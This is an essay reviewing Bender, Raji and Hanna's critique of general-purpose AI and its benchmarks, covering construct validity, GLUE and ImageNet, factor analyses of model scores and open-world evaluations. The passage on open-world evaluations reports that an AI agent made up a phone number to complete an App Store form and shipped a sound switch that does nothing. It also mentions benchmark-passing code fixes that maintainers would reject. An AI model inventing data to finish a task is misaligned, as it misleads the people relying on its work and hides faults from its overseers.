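# Bender, Raji and Hanna's critique of general-purpose AI and its benchmarks

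## The authors, the three works and what "general" means

Emily M. Bender, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Alex Hanna are prominent critics of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that developers offer for an open-ended range of tasks. Since 2021 they and several co-authors have argued that no benchmark (a shared set of test data with a scoring rule) can measure general ability, and that claims of generality are too vague to test properly. They want developers to build AI systems for stated purposes and evaluate them against those purposes. The argument appears in two research papers and a popular book, which make different claims and have different authors, though Bender co-wrote all three and is the only person who did.

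### Who wrote what

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji, Bender, Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Denton and Hanna, argues against general benchmarks. They called it a position paper, and it argues from how existing benchmarks are designed and used, without a new experiment. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. At the time, Raji was at the Mozilla Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley, Bender and Paullada were linguists at the University of Washington, and Denton and Hanna worked at Google Research.

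Bender wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (March 2021) without Raji or Hanna. Her listed co-authors were Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", who is Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell appears under her real name in a 2023 statement by the listed authors, which Bender, in *Media*, includes among her public writings. The paper is about the risks of ever larger language models. Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, summarizes it as a survey of the environmental and financial costs, the undocumented training data and the capacity of fluent text to mislead. The four used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that joins words by probability, without reference to meaning. They discussed generality only briefly, doubting that beating tests of language understanding brought anyone closer to a system with general understanding of language.

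The paper is also famous for a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell jointly led the ethical AI team. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that managers ordered her in November 2020 to retract the paper or take the authors' names off it, ignored her six-page reply and then dismissed her. Google called her departure a resignation, and its research head, Jeff Dean, said the paper "didn't meet our bar", according to Prometheus Root's *Timnit Gebru*.

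The third work is Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025), written for general readers. It criticizes far more than either paper does: what AI companies promise, who profits, and what the products do to work, health and the environment.

On the third anniversary of their podcast, Hanna and Bender (2025) told the story of their collaboration. They knew each other from Twitter, and in 2020 Bender accepted an invitation to join Hanna and others who were working on research papers. The group produced three publications. Raji led the benchmark paper, and Paullada led another on how the field collects and uses data. Once the papers were done, the group turned into a group chat.

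The podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* began after Bender asked in a chat how to take apart a video of a talk she thought was pure hype. Mitchell suggested heckling it in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters mock bad films. Soon afterwards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, published an essay that Medium listed as an hour-long read, too long for Bender's usual thread of tweets. She and Hanna read it aloud on a livestream in the late summer of 2022, which took three episodes. For the third, they wore trucker hats printed with a picture from the museum book. KQED reports that the podcast then grew into their book. Bender and Hanna first met in person in March 2025.

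Their training partly explains what they emphasize. TIME reports that Bender is a linguist first and does not consider herself an AI researcher. Bianet's *We need not AI but technology that works for people* notes that Hanna is a sociologist who left Google's ethical AI team for the Distributed AI Research Institute. When an engineer reports that a system understands language, Bender and Hanna tend to ask what "understands" means and who benefits from using the word.

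### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to fill a gap in a text or come next. Developers run the program on huge amounts of writing and adjust it to bring its predictions closer to what people wrote. ChatGPT and its rivals are built on such models.

For decades, the predictions were a minor component of other software. A dictation program, for example, could use a language model to choose the more plausible of two transcripts that sounded alike. Bender's lecture slides also list machine translation, grammar checking, autocorrect and search. Researchers then found that embeddings, the numerical representations of words produced by training, improved almost every kind of language technology. The step to chatbots came when developers used language models to generate text instead of ranking it, by repeatedly predicting the next word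 and adding it to the text.

A model that produces text this way can do many tasks by continuing a text. If the text is an article followed by the word "Summary", a likely continuation is a summary. If it is several French sentences, each with its English version, and then one more French sentence, a likely continuation is a translation. Companies also tune their systems to produce output that human raters score highly, and add a chat window. In another set of slides, Bender includes the users in this list of components, because people reflexively imagine a mind behind any text they can make sense of.

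Agüera y Arcas and Bender disagree about how many tasks such a system has learned. In his essay, Agüera y Arcas gave the example of a sentence about a volcano with one word blanked out for the model to guess. He wrote that the exercise tests reading comprehension if the missing word is "volcano", general knowledge if it is "cone", and specialised geography if it is the name of an obscure mountain. Bender replied on the podcast that the exercise is the same every time and tests only knowledge of how word forms are distributed in text. They agree about the training procedure but disagree about what a program must have learned in order to guess well, which can't be determined from the procedure alone.

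Researchers have tried to settle this with benchmarks. Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability, and that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. The metric reduces performance to a single number, so researchers can rank systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, served as a benchmark for object recognition. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, which each combine several language tasks, did the same for English.

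Benchmarking is older than machine learning. In the 1960s, benchmark programs helped customers choose a computer by running the same typical jobs on several machines and comparing their performance. By 1976 the method was common, and US government buyers were using standard libraries of mock programs for jobs such as file management and word processing. These buyers knew roughly what work the machine would have to do.

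### Three senses of generalization

Researchers value generality but don't always mean the same thing by it. In her January 2026 encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender cites Abeba Birhane and colleagues' finding that "generalization" was the second most common value in a sample of machine learning papers. She then draws on other researchers to distinguish three senses of the word.

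In the first sense, a system generalizes if it works on data its developers did not use to build it. Suppose a team training a speech recogniser sets aside a thousand recordings until the program is finished. If the program transcribes those about as well as the ones it trained on, it has generalized. Testing this way is ordinary good practice, and the result doesn't show how well the program would do any other task.

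In the second sense, "general" describes the method. Engineers can train one type of algorithm on labelled photographs to get a program that names objects, or on sentences paired with their translations to get a program that translates. The algorithm is general-purpose because it suits many kinds of data, but each of these programs does only the task it was trained for.

The third is the ambition to build a "general learning algorithm" that would learn as flexibly as people do. A person can pick up a card game from a few minutes' explanation, learn to drive the next month and take up a new trade at forty. The ambition goes back to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. In it, John McCarthy and his co-authors conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

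Bender objects chiefly to the third sense, which she calls "far more problematic"; she has no objection to unseen test data or adaptable algorithms. Her scientific reason is that researchers pursuing general learning have accepted poor substitutes for it, such as the size of ImageNet or the variety of tasks in SuperGLUE. Her social reason is that these machines learn from data, so for them to learn everything a person can, all human experience would have to be turned into data. She connects this to the exploitation of the workers who label the data and to programs that supposedly identify criminals from their faces.

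A present-day chatbot does not fit this scheme well. One trained system translates, summarises and writes computer code, so it does more than handle unseen examples of a single task. It is also not a family of specialised programs that share an algorithm, and it can do all of this without learning as flexibly as a person. Raji and colleagues came closer to describing such a system in 2021, when they discussed GLUE. They observed that someone who knows a language can use it in any task that involves that language. They therefore conceded that a benchmark that checks whether training on one task helps with others tests, in principle, for a "specific and potentially well-defined kind of generalizability". Bender's later scheme has no obvious place for this kind.

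Bender goes further in her 2026 article, arguing that protein-shape predictors, chess programs, translation software and chatbots are separate, purpose-built systems, and that the single label "AI" makes them look like one flexible machine. This is a fair description of the particular programs she cites. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field prepared for governments, defines general-purpose systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform a variety of tasks. It includes even models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules, because developers can adapt them. Those models are closely related to the protein-shape predictors that Bender calls purpose-built.

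This disagreement is therefore partly, but not entirely, about wording. Anyone who calls a chatbot purpose-built has to say what its purpose is, and only "producing plausible text" is broad enough to cover everything people do with it. Bender would probably accept that description, since she classes large language models among "synthetic media generating machines", but people who use a chatbot to fix their code would describe its purpose differently.

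### AGI, and the "everything machine"

None of these senses of "general" is quite the same as the one in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hoped-for system that would be as capable as people across most or all mental work. AGI has no agreed definition. The journalist Karen Hao reports that OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

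Raji and colleagues set AGI aside to address what they saw as the more immediate and "logically prior" question of whether anyone can back up a claim of general ability within a single domain, such as vision or language. The order makes sense, because a laboratory that cannot show general skill with language has little basis for claiming general skill at everything. They also said that they did not deny the usefulness of the benchmarks they criticised. *The AI Con* is much less restrained. In it, Bender and Hanna attack AGI itself, both as a goal and as a sales pitch. They published an article called "The Myth of AGI" in June 2025, and an excerpt from the book on the same subject appeared the next day. A reader can accept the 2021 paper's argument and still think the book is wrong about AGI.

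The phrase "everything machine" probably did not come from this group, although it sounds as if it did. The main text of the benchmark paper does not contain it, although the paper's title includes the word "everything". Karen Hao said in an interview recorded in 2025, Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, that companies position their technology as "an everything machine that can do anything". In *Karen Hao's "Everything Machines"*, the German writer Jürgen Geuter, who blogs as tante, credits her with coining the term "as far as I know". His post was in circulation by 3 August 2025, when Nielsen (2025) quoted it in *Friction and not being touched*.

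The critics have their own phrases for general-purpose AI. Gebru, interviewed in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), refers to the "one giant model for everything approach". Her example is Whisper, a speech recognition model that doctors use to transcribe patient notes. She says it once transcribed a remark about a man's necklace as a report of a killing with a knife. On the podcast, Bender and Hanna (2024) mocked the slogan "GPTs are GPTs", a pun on the models' initials and "general purpose technologies", which Bender explained as "They can do anything." In 2022 she had referred to "the general purpose thing" and pointed out that a company without the time to fix the problems with it could decide not to build it.

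## Why the authors say no benchmark can measure general ability

Raji and colleagues compare influential AI benchmarks to the museum in the picture book behind their 2021 paper's title. In the book, the Muppet Grover walks through rooms called "The Tall Hall", "The Carrot Room" and "Things You Find On a Wall". When he thinks he has seen everything, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE are also finite collections that particular people put together under particular constraints, yet researchers and companies treat high scores on them as progress towards vision or language understanding in general. They don't think adding to the collections would help, because they object to the claim that a benchmark can cover everything.

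### From speech recognition to "understanding"

These benchmarks descend from the Common Task Framework. Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted it from the 1980s for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors receive public training data with the right answers attached, each tries to build a program that finds the rule linking the data to the answers, and a neutral referee scores the results. Critics had accused the field of falling for glamorous theories, and the framework let researchers respond with measured performance. Researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

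The method suited narrow tasks such as transcribing phone calls. Anyone can compare a program's transcript with what the callers said, and the more closely a benchmark's recordings resemble real calls, the better the benchmark is. No such comparison is possible for "language understanding", because it isn't a job that anyone does on its own. Raji and colleagues argue that when researchers stretched the method to cover it, they began supporting grand claims with a method that had guarded against them.

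They describe the problem as one of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems in English. A child who is still learning English may calculate well and still fail, because the test also measures reading. The school could detect this by checking whether pupils' marks follow their reading scores more closely than their scores on other arithmetic tests. A test with only addition questions would have a different flaw, because it would leave out most of arithmetic.

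Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote extra examples for the *GLUE* benchmark to diagnose what their early systems could do, including whether they could tell if one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the systems did fairly well on sentences with words like "all", but reacting to the word itself often seemed to be enough to get the right answer. A good score on those sentences is therefore weak evidence that a system can follow the logic.

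### An arbitrary choice of tasks

Raji and colleagues say that if a benchmark tested a general ability, its designers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. They find that designers mostly used whatever material was available. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for other purposes. The categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and the branch for people included slurs that later researchers exposed.

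GLUE's designers chose nine existing datasets because the field already accepted them as challenging and interesting. Raji and colleagues mistakenly attribute to GLUE the selection process of its successor, SuperGLUE. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe a public call that drew about 30 proposals, many of which they rejected because of licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They also had more principled criteria, such as that a task should test understanding of and reasoning about English text.

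Even so, practical criteria shaped which tasks SuperGLUE included. The team excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes. They also required reliable automatic scoring, which ruled out some writing tasks. These decisions were sensible for running a competition, but they meant that a test of "general-purpose language understanding" never required a system to write a paragraph.

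The 2021 paper also miscounts GLUE's tasks. It lists two on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference, but GLUE has three on similarity and paraphrase, for a total of nine. The error doesn't affect the argument that the tasks vary little, because eight of the nine involve labeling a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the ninth involves rating how similar two sentences are.

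Another complaint is that these benchmarks mix knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. Two of SuperGLUE's sample questions show this. In one, a passage says that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's root beer, and the system must say whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. The answer is no, but only a reader who knows that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are rivals can be sure. In the other, a passage reports the death of the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the system must decide whether it follows that Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the passage doesn't mention it, so the right answer is "false". Outside knowledge helps with the first question and hurts with the second, yet both count towards one score. Raji and colleagues point out that knowledge of English carries over from one text to another, while knowledge of the world has no natural limit, so a fixed set of questions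 can cover knowledge of English far better than knowledge of the world.

### Data without context

The second fault is where the data come from. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, tried to find out where ImageNet's photographs came from. Of those they could place, about 45% were from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They then asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A program trained on ImageNet was likely to label these men as chain mail.

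Raji and colleagues rely on this study but report it loosely. They give India's share as 1.2%, apparently swapping the digits, and say that over 60% of ImageNet's pictures came from a few Western countries. Shankar and colleagues gave the 60% figure for a different collection, Open Images, though they also found that a few countries dominated ImageNet. The corrected figures still support the argument, since India has about a sixth of the world's people.

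The 2021 authors say that no collection is neutral, and that calling one "general" gives its makers an excuse not to report what it leaves out. This fault looks the easiest of the three to reduce, since makers could gather pictures from more places and document the gaps, but the authors doubt that this would be enough. ImageNet's creators had already reported that its size limited how much people could label by hand.

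### Averages, contests and marketing

The third fault is how people combine the scores. GLUE and SuperGLUE both rank systems by an average in which every task counts equally. The SuperGLUE team said they had no fair way to weight the tasks. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who objected in 2012 that the same percentage means different things on different tasks. She suggested that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that people deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or more. The numbers below are invented to illustrate her point.

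| | Irises | Poisonous or edible mushrooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Model B | 85% | 99% | 92% |

Models A and B have the same average score on a leaderboard, and both identify irises accurately enough. But out of a hundred mushrooms, model A misjudges fifteen and model B misjudges one. Only model B comes near the accuracy that mushroom picking needs, and the average score doesn't show this.

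By July 2019, about a year after GLUE's release, the best system averaged 88.4 on the benchmark, against an estimated 87.1 for people, according to the SuperGLUE team. But it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. On GLUE's separate diagnostic examples, people had scored 0.80 out of 1, while systems reached 0.42. To their credit, GLUE's designers published these gaps and built a harder test in response.

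Leaderboards also influence what researchers work on. In the 1960s, chess drew AI researchers towards searching deep trees of possible moves, at the expense of other problems and methods. Raji and colleagues argue that general benchmarks have similarly favoured very large models, because researchers confuse size with generality. They also acknowledge that ImageNet made the current deep learning movement possible, and that GLUE provided the first effective demonstration of BERT, an influential Google language model. This history counts partly against their argument, because the ImageNet contest still helped researchers identify a method that later worked on many other kinds of data, even though its categories may have been arbitrary.

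Bender, Raji and Hanna say the worst distortion occurs in marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to inflate its claims about its products.

### What they would use instead

Raji and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated context. They propose other ways to study broader abilities, which they describe in an appendix. The appendix begins by explaining that a benchmark was originally a mark on a building that showed where a surveyor's bench had stood. The authors observe that surveyors want to know the shape of the land, not who has gone furthest along one trail.

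One method is the test suite, whose designers list the kinds of example a system might meet and write items for each. An ordinary benchmark samples from a larger collection, so rare kinds of example stay rare. In an audit, the tester balances the items across groups of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this for commercial face-analysis programs in 2018 and found that error rates were highest for women with darker skin, a disparity that did not show in the overall accuracy figures. In adversarial testing, researchers look for pairs of nearly identical examples where the system gets one right and the other wrong.

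Other methods start from a system's output. Error analysis means reading the mistakes to find a pattern. A translation program might regularly drop the word "not", which reverses the meaning of a sentence but barely changes the standard scores. Analysts can also break results down by group, or change a single detail, such as a reference to someone's identity, and see whether the output changes. In ablation, which Allen Newell named in 1975 after similar studies in biology, engineers remove one component at a time and measure what each contributed. The authors would also report energy use, memory use and whether small changes in the training data disrupt the system.

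None of this yields a quick ranking, which the authors consider an advantage. Their criticism still partly applies to test suites, since a test suite is also a finite list that somebody chose. But people use test suites to find weaknesses, and an incomplete list of weaknesses can still be useful.

The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It deals with benchmarks made of fixed data and largely leaves out demonstrations of systems playing games. Its case studies also predate AI agents, which take many steps with software tools, so its argument needs some adapting to apply to tests of agents.

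### Can a finite test support a general claim?

Raji and colleagues call benchmarks "inherently specific, finite and contextual". Being finite can't be the decisive defect, because a finite test can still provide evidence about what it doesn't cover. A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour on a few local roads, and the result is still some evidence of how that person will drive elsewhere. Pollsters estimate the views of millions of people by asking a thousand or so.

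Pollsters need a defined population and a sound way to draw from it. A hospital could meet both conditions by testing how well a system summarises a random sample of last year's patient notes. Nobody can do the same for language in general, because there is no list of everything people do with language and no agreement on how much a contract should count relative to a joke. The objection about sampling therefore mostly supports the authors' argument, since a benchmark whose population is defined well enough to sample is close to the well-scoped kind they recommend.

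Psychologists offer a better answer to the objection that the choice of tasks is arbitrary. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor behind all the scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the general factors from independently built test batteries correlate at above 0.95. If AI systems behaved the same way, the choice of tasks would matter much less, because almost any varied set would rank them in roughly the same order.

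Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks in which one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounts for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40–60% for people.

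Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. He took 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with results on twelve benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, meant to imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a method that allowed for several separate abilities accounted for 81%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a benchmark score is informative only about that benchmark's questions.

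But a common factor doesn't have to be a single ability. If a school gave spelling and sprinting tests to children aged four to fourteen, the two sets of scores would rise together because older children are better at both. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half the variation in his main factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in his data was largely a proxy for model size. Newer and larger models are better at many things, which is a kind of general progress, but this doesn't show that one underlying skill produces the improvement.

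The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's figure fell from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The later group had only four models, too few to confirm a decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that a single number predicts most scores well but doesn't show where each model is strong or weak. Some, for example, are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

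Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks can still give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors tend to cancel out. This works for unrelated errors, such as wrong answer keys, but not for biases that all the tests share, and AI benchmarks share several. Most of them, for example, use tasks that someone can specify exactly and a computer can mark, so adding more such benchmarks will not show how systems cope with other kinds of work. Zhu acknowledges that his results leave open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

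Bender sets a stricter condition in her 2026 encyclopedia article, where she says that claims about a model's "capabilities" are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces better answers than chance. That seems too strict for predicting how a model will perform. Universities use exam results to choose students without a theory of how the brain does algebra, because they can check later how the students do. The condition is more reasonable for claims that a model "reasons", since those are about how it gets its answers.

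Many benchmark designers don't attempt even the weaker check. According to Zhu, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### Open-world evaluations

Researchers can learn what benchmarks miss by watching an AI agent do a real job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose doing this regularly, and cite the 2021 paper on the limited construct validity of benchmarks. They define an open-world evaluation as a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, that researchers judge by closely reading the agent's records. The researchers may step in when something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent.

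For their first trial, they told an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it couldn't find login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied.

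The records also showed that the agent made up a phone number to fill in a form, and that the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. A pass mark would have hidden both problems. Checking the records for such faults is close to the error analysis that Raji and colleagues recommended, applied to a single long piece of work.

In 2021, Raji and colleagues were mainly worried that benchmarks make systems look better than they are. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this happens, and mention software fixes that pass a benchmark's automatic tests but that the project's maintainers would reject. They add that benchmarks can also make systems look worse than they are, when an agent fails because of a rate limit or an awkward web page, or because testers can't afford to run it for long enough on hundreds of tasks.

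Kapoor and colleagues want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them, because the two methods have opposite weaknesses. Other researchers can't repeat an open-world trial exactly, and one success shows that an agent can do something but not how often it would. The method also can't rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of different agents do.

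## Why the authors want systems built for stated purposes

A developer could accept everything in the benchmark paper and still build ever larger models, testing them some other way. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask whether anyone needs such models. The recent models they survey range from Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion. The training text grew from 16 to 745 gigabytes.

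### Form, meaning and the garden path

Their best-known argument comes from linguistics. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings, but a language model trains only on the forms. The four authors conclude that a model of any size has no access to meaning. Bender later illustrated this with a thought experiment about a visitor to the National Library of Thailand who knows no Thai and finds every picture and translation removed. The visitor could spend years learning which words tend to follow which without learning what any of them mean.

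People find meaning in a model's output because they read it as if someone had written it. The paper reprints a passage about the Wagner mercenary group that was produced by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It includes a detailed biography of the group's leader, including a seat in the Russian parliament and frequent trips to Syria. Bender and colleagues use the passage to show how easily readers imagine an informed author, and don't discuss which details are true.

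As in Bender's dispute with Agüera y Arcas, it may not follow that a model trained only on linguistic form has no access to meaning. People write about the world, so a program might recover some information about it from patterns in their writing. But much of the paper doesn't depend on this inference, because a model that understood every word could still waste energy or repeat slurs from its training data.

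The authors suspect that high scores on tests of understanding have led researchers "down the garden path". One study they cite, by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019), used a test in which a system picks the assumption that connects a reason to a conclusion. The language model BERT was right 77% of the time, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it relied on cue words such as "not". When they added mirror-image questions, so that the cues no longer favoured either answer, its accuracy fell to about chance.

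This is good evidence that BERT relied on shortcuts in one test. It doesn't establish the authors' broader claim that models do such tasks without understanding any language, since a model might use shortcuts where a test allows them and do something better elsewhere. Their complaint about wasted effort needs less proof. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper. Researchers who spent their time beating English tests with BERT had less time for methods suited to languages with little written text.

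### What scale costs

The critique's energy and cost figures come from Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one large translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also estimated that this kind of search cost about $150,000 in computing for each 0.1-point gain on a standard English-to-German translation score.

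The 284-tonne figure was far too high. Later in 2021, a team that included Google's Jeff Dean calculated that the search had produced about 3 tonnes, because it had used small trial models and efficient hardware. The authors' point about fairness still holds. They note that the sea may cover most of the Maldives by 2100, and that nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

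Size also makes it harder to know what is in the data. GPT-3's developers filtered their web text to resemble pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users in 2016 were men. The makers of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad words". The authors argue that this removed pornography but also removed some writing by LGBTQ people. They say a team has "documentation debt" when it didn't record what it was collecting and now has too much data to go back over. They recommend setting a budget for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as it will cover.

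A team that followed this rule would probably not have built GPT-3 or the chatbots that came after it, even though curators can describe the sources and check samples instead of reading everything. At six characters a word, GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text come to about 95 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 700 years to finish them.

The authors consider who might lose if the field "backs off from the path of ever larger LMs". Their example is automatic captioning, which helps deaf people and depends partly on language models. They argue that the largest models were too slow for live captions, and that most languages will never have terabytes of text, so researchers need other methods. If large models proved essential, the authors would want to keep them for captioning while limiting the harm from generated text, perhaps by watermarking it.

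They also want developers to plan for failure. In a pre-mortem, a technique from business, a team assumes before building anything that its project has failed and works out why. A team planning a translation tool might imagine the police arresting someone over a mistranslated greeting. That happened in 2017, when Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Another method is value sensitive design, in which developers identify everyone a system will affect, including people who never use it, and find out what matters to them. The authors also want researchers to choose tasks with uses concrete enough that those people can help with the design.

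### Naming what a system automates

Four years later, Bender and Hanna turned this preference for concrete tasks into advice for the public in *The AI Con*. They call "AI" a marketing term that refers to no coherent set of technologies, and they prefer "automation". They sort what companies sell as AI into five kinds: making decisions such as who gets bail, classifying things such as faces, recommending films or products, transcribing and translating, and generating text and images. They argue that selling all of these under one name makes each product seem more credible because of the others. Someone impressed by a chatbot may trust a bail program more, although the chatbot's fluency is no evidence that the bail program makes good decisions.

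A label can cover very different things without being a con. "Medicine" includes aspirin and heart surgery, and nobody thinks evidence that one works shows that the other does. But the comparison also supports Bender and Hanna's case for systems built for stated purposes, because regulators approve a drug for a particular condition, after trials on patients who have it, rather than approving medicine in general.

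The book gives readers questions to ask about any product. According to GeekWire, these include what the tool automates, how its makers built it and whose labour they used. Scroll.in adds who benefits, who suffers and what recourse they have. Eye magazine describes the last chapter's checklist as a guide to "everyday resistance".

These questions apply well to one of the book's own examples. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped British students from sitting their A-level exams, officials used an algorithm to assign grades. It relied partly on the results of earlier students at the same schools, so officials were grading each student partly on facts about other people. A strong student at a weak school could therefore receive an unfairly low grade. Officials replaced the grades with teachers' assessments only after a public outcry, including a protest by hundreds of students outside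 the prime minister's residence.

Bender and Hanna approve of machine learning tools with a clear scope, thorough testing and suitable training data, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need most attention. Bender told GeekWire that she judges uses of automation "case by case".

Many of the failures in Bender and Hanna's book, however, involve narrow systems. The grading algorithm had a single task, as did Facebook's translator and the face-recognition software that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff for crimes they hadn't committed. A stated purpose makes it easier to see what went wrong, but it didn't stop the police from trusting a bad match. It is therefore only part of what Bender and Hanna need, because preventing such failures also depends heavily on testing.

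They list no such acceptable uses for AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object that people define it to suit their own interests. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears a promise or warning about AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to paper over. That is a reasonable way to look for motives, but a speaker with bad motives may still be right about the technology.

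### Can anyone test a system meant for everything?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres connected the lack of a definition to safety in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). Most of their paper traces the ambition to build AGI back to eugenics through seven related ideologies, whose initials make up the acronym. But Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. It goes roughly as follows:

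1. To test whether a product is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and how people will use it.
2. Nobody can specify this for a system that is meant to do any task in any circumstances.
3. Engineers therefore can't properly test such a system for safety.
4. Developers shouldn't build systems that nobody can properly test.
5. They should instead work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

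Their example, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, is Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific text and released in November 2022. Meta advertised it for summarising papers, solving maths problems "and more". The public demonstration lasted three days, during which scientists shared examples of the fake citations and other nonsense it produced.

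Raji had already made a broader complaint in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), where she and three co-authors argued that researchers and policymakers debate the ethics of AI systems without first checking that the systems work. Bender summarises their survey of documented failures, in which some developers had attempted an impossible task, while others had made engineering mistakes or built something that broke down in ordinary use. Sellers had also exaggerated what their products could do. These problems can occur with a narrow product, but they are harder to detect in a general one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints their classification of failures, notes that because representative tests are difficult to design, it is hard to say anything definite about how well general-purpose AI works.

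The first step of Gebru and Torres's argument is too strong if it requires a complete list of uses. A knife maker can check that the handle won't snap without knowing everything people will cut. Similarly, developers can test a chatbot for particular dangers, such as lethal medical advice, or study how people use it. *Stochastic Parrots* allowed for this when it said that exploring likely uses can reveal risks even if nobody can cover them all.

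They also explained why such tests miss problems. Someone auditing a model for bias must choose in advance which groups to check, and most auditors start from the categories in US law. The software that scores text for abuse is also unreliable, and has rated sentences as more toxic because they mentioned a marginalised group. So tests of an open-ended system can find dangers, but they are a weak basis for declaring it safe in general. This is a weaker claim than saying such systems can't be tested. Whether it is enough to rule out building them depends on how much harm an untested use could do.

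### Is the claim of generality unfalsifiable?

Bender calls claims of general ability "unsupported", Hanna and Bender say that AGI lacks a precise meaning, and the benchmark paper's main text argues from construct validity. These positions are all easier to defend than the stronger charge that such claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against them. The word "unfalsifiable" doesn't appear in the main text of *Stochastic Parrots*, "The Myth of AGI" or Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article.

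A single failure refutes the literal claim that a system can do any task, and no finite number of successes can prove it. But no person can do every task either, so holding a machine to that standard would be unfair. Defenders of AGI usually say "most tasks" instead, a claim that a single failure doesn't refute.

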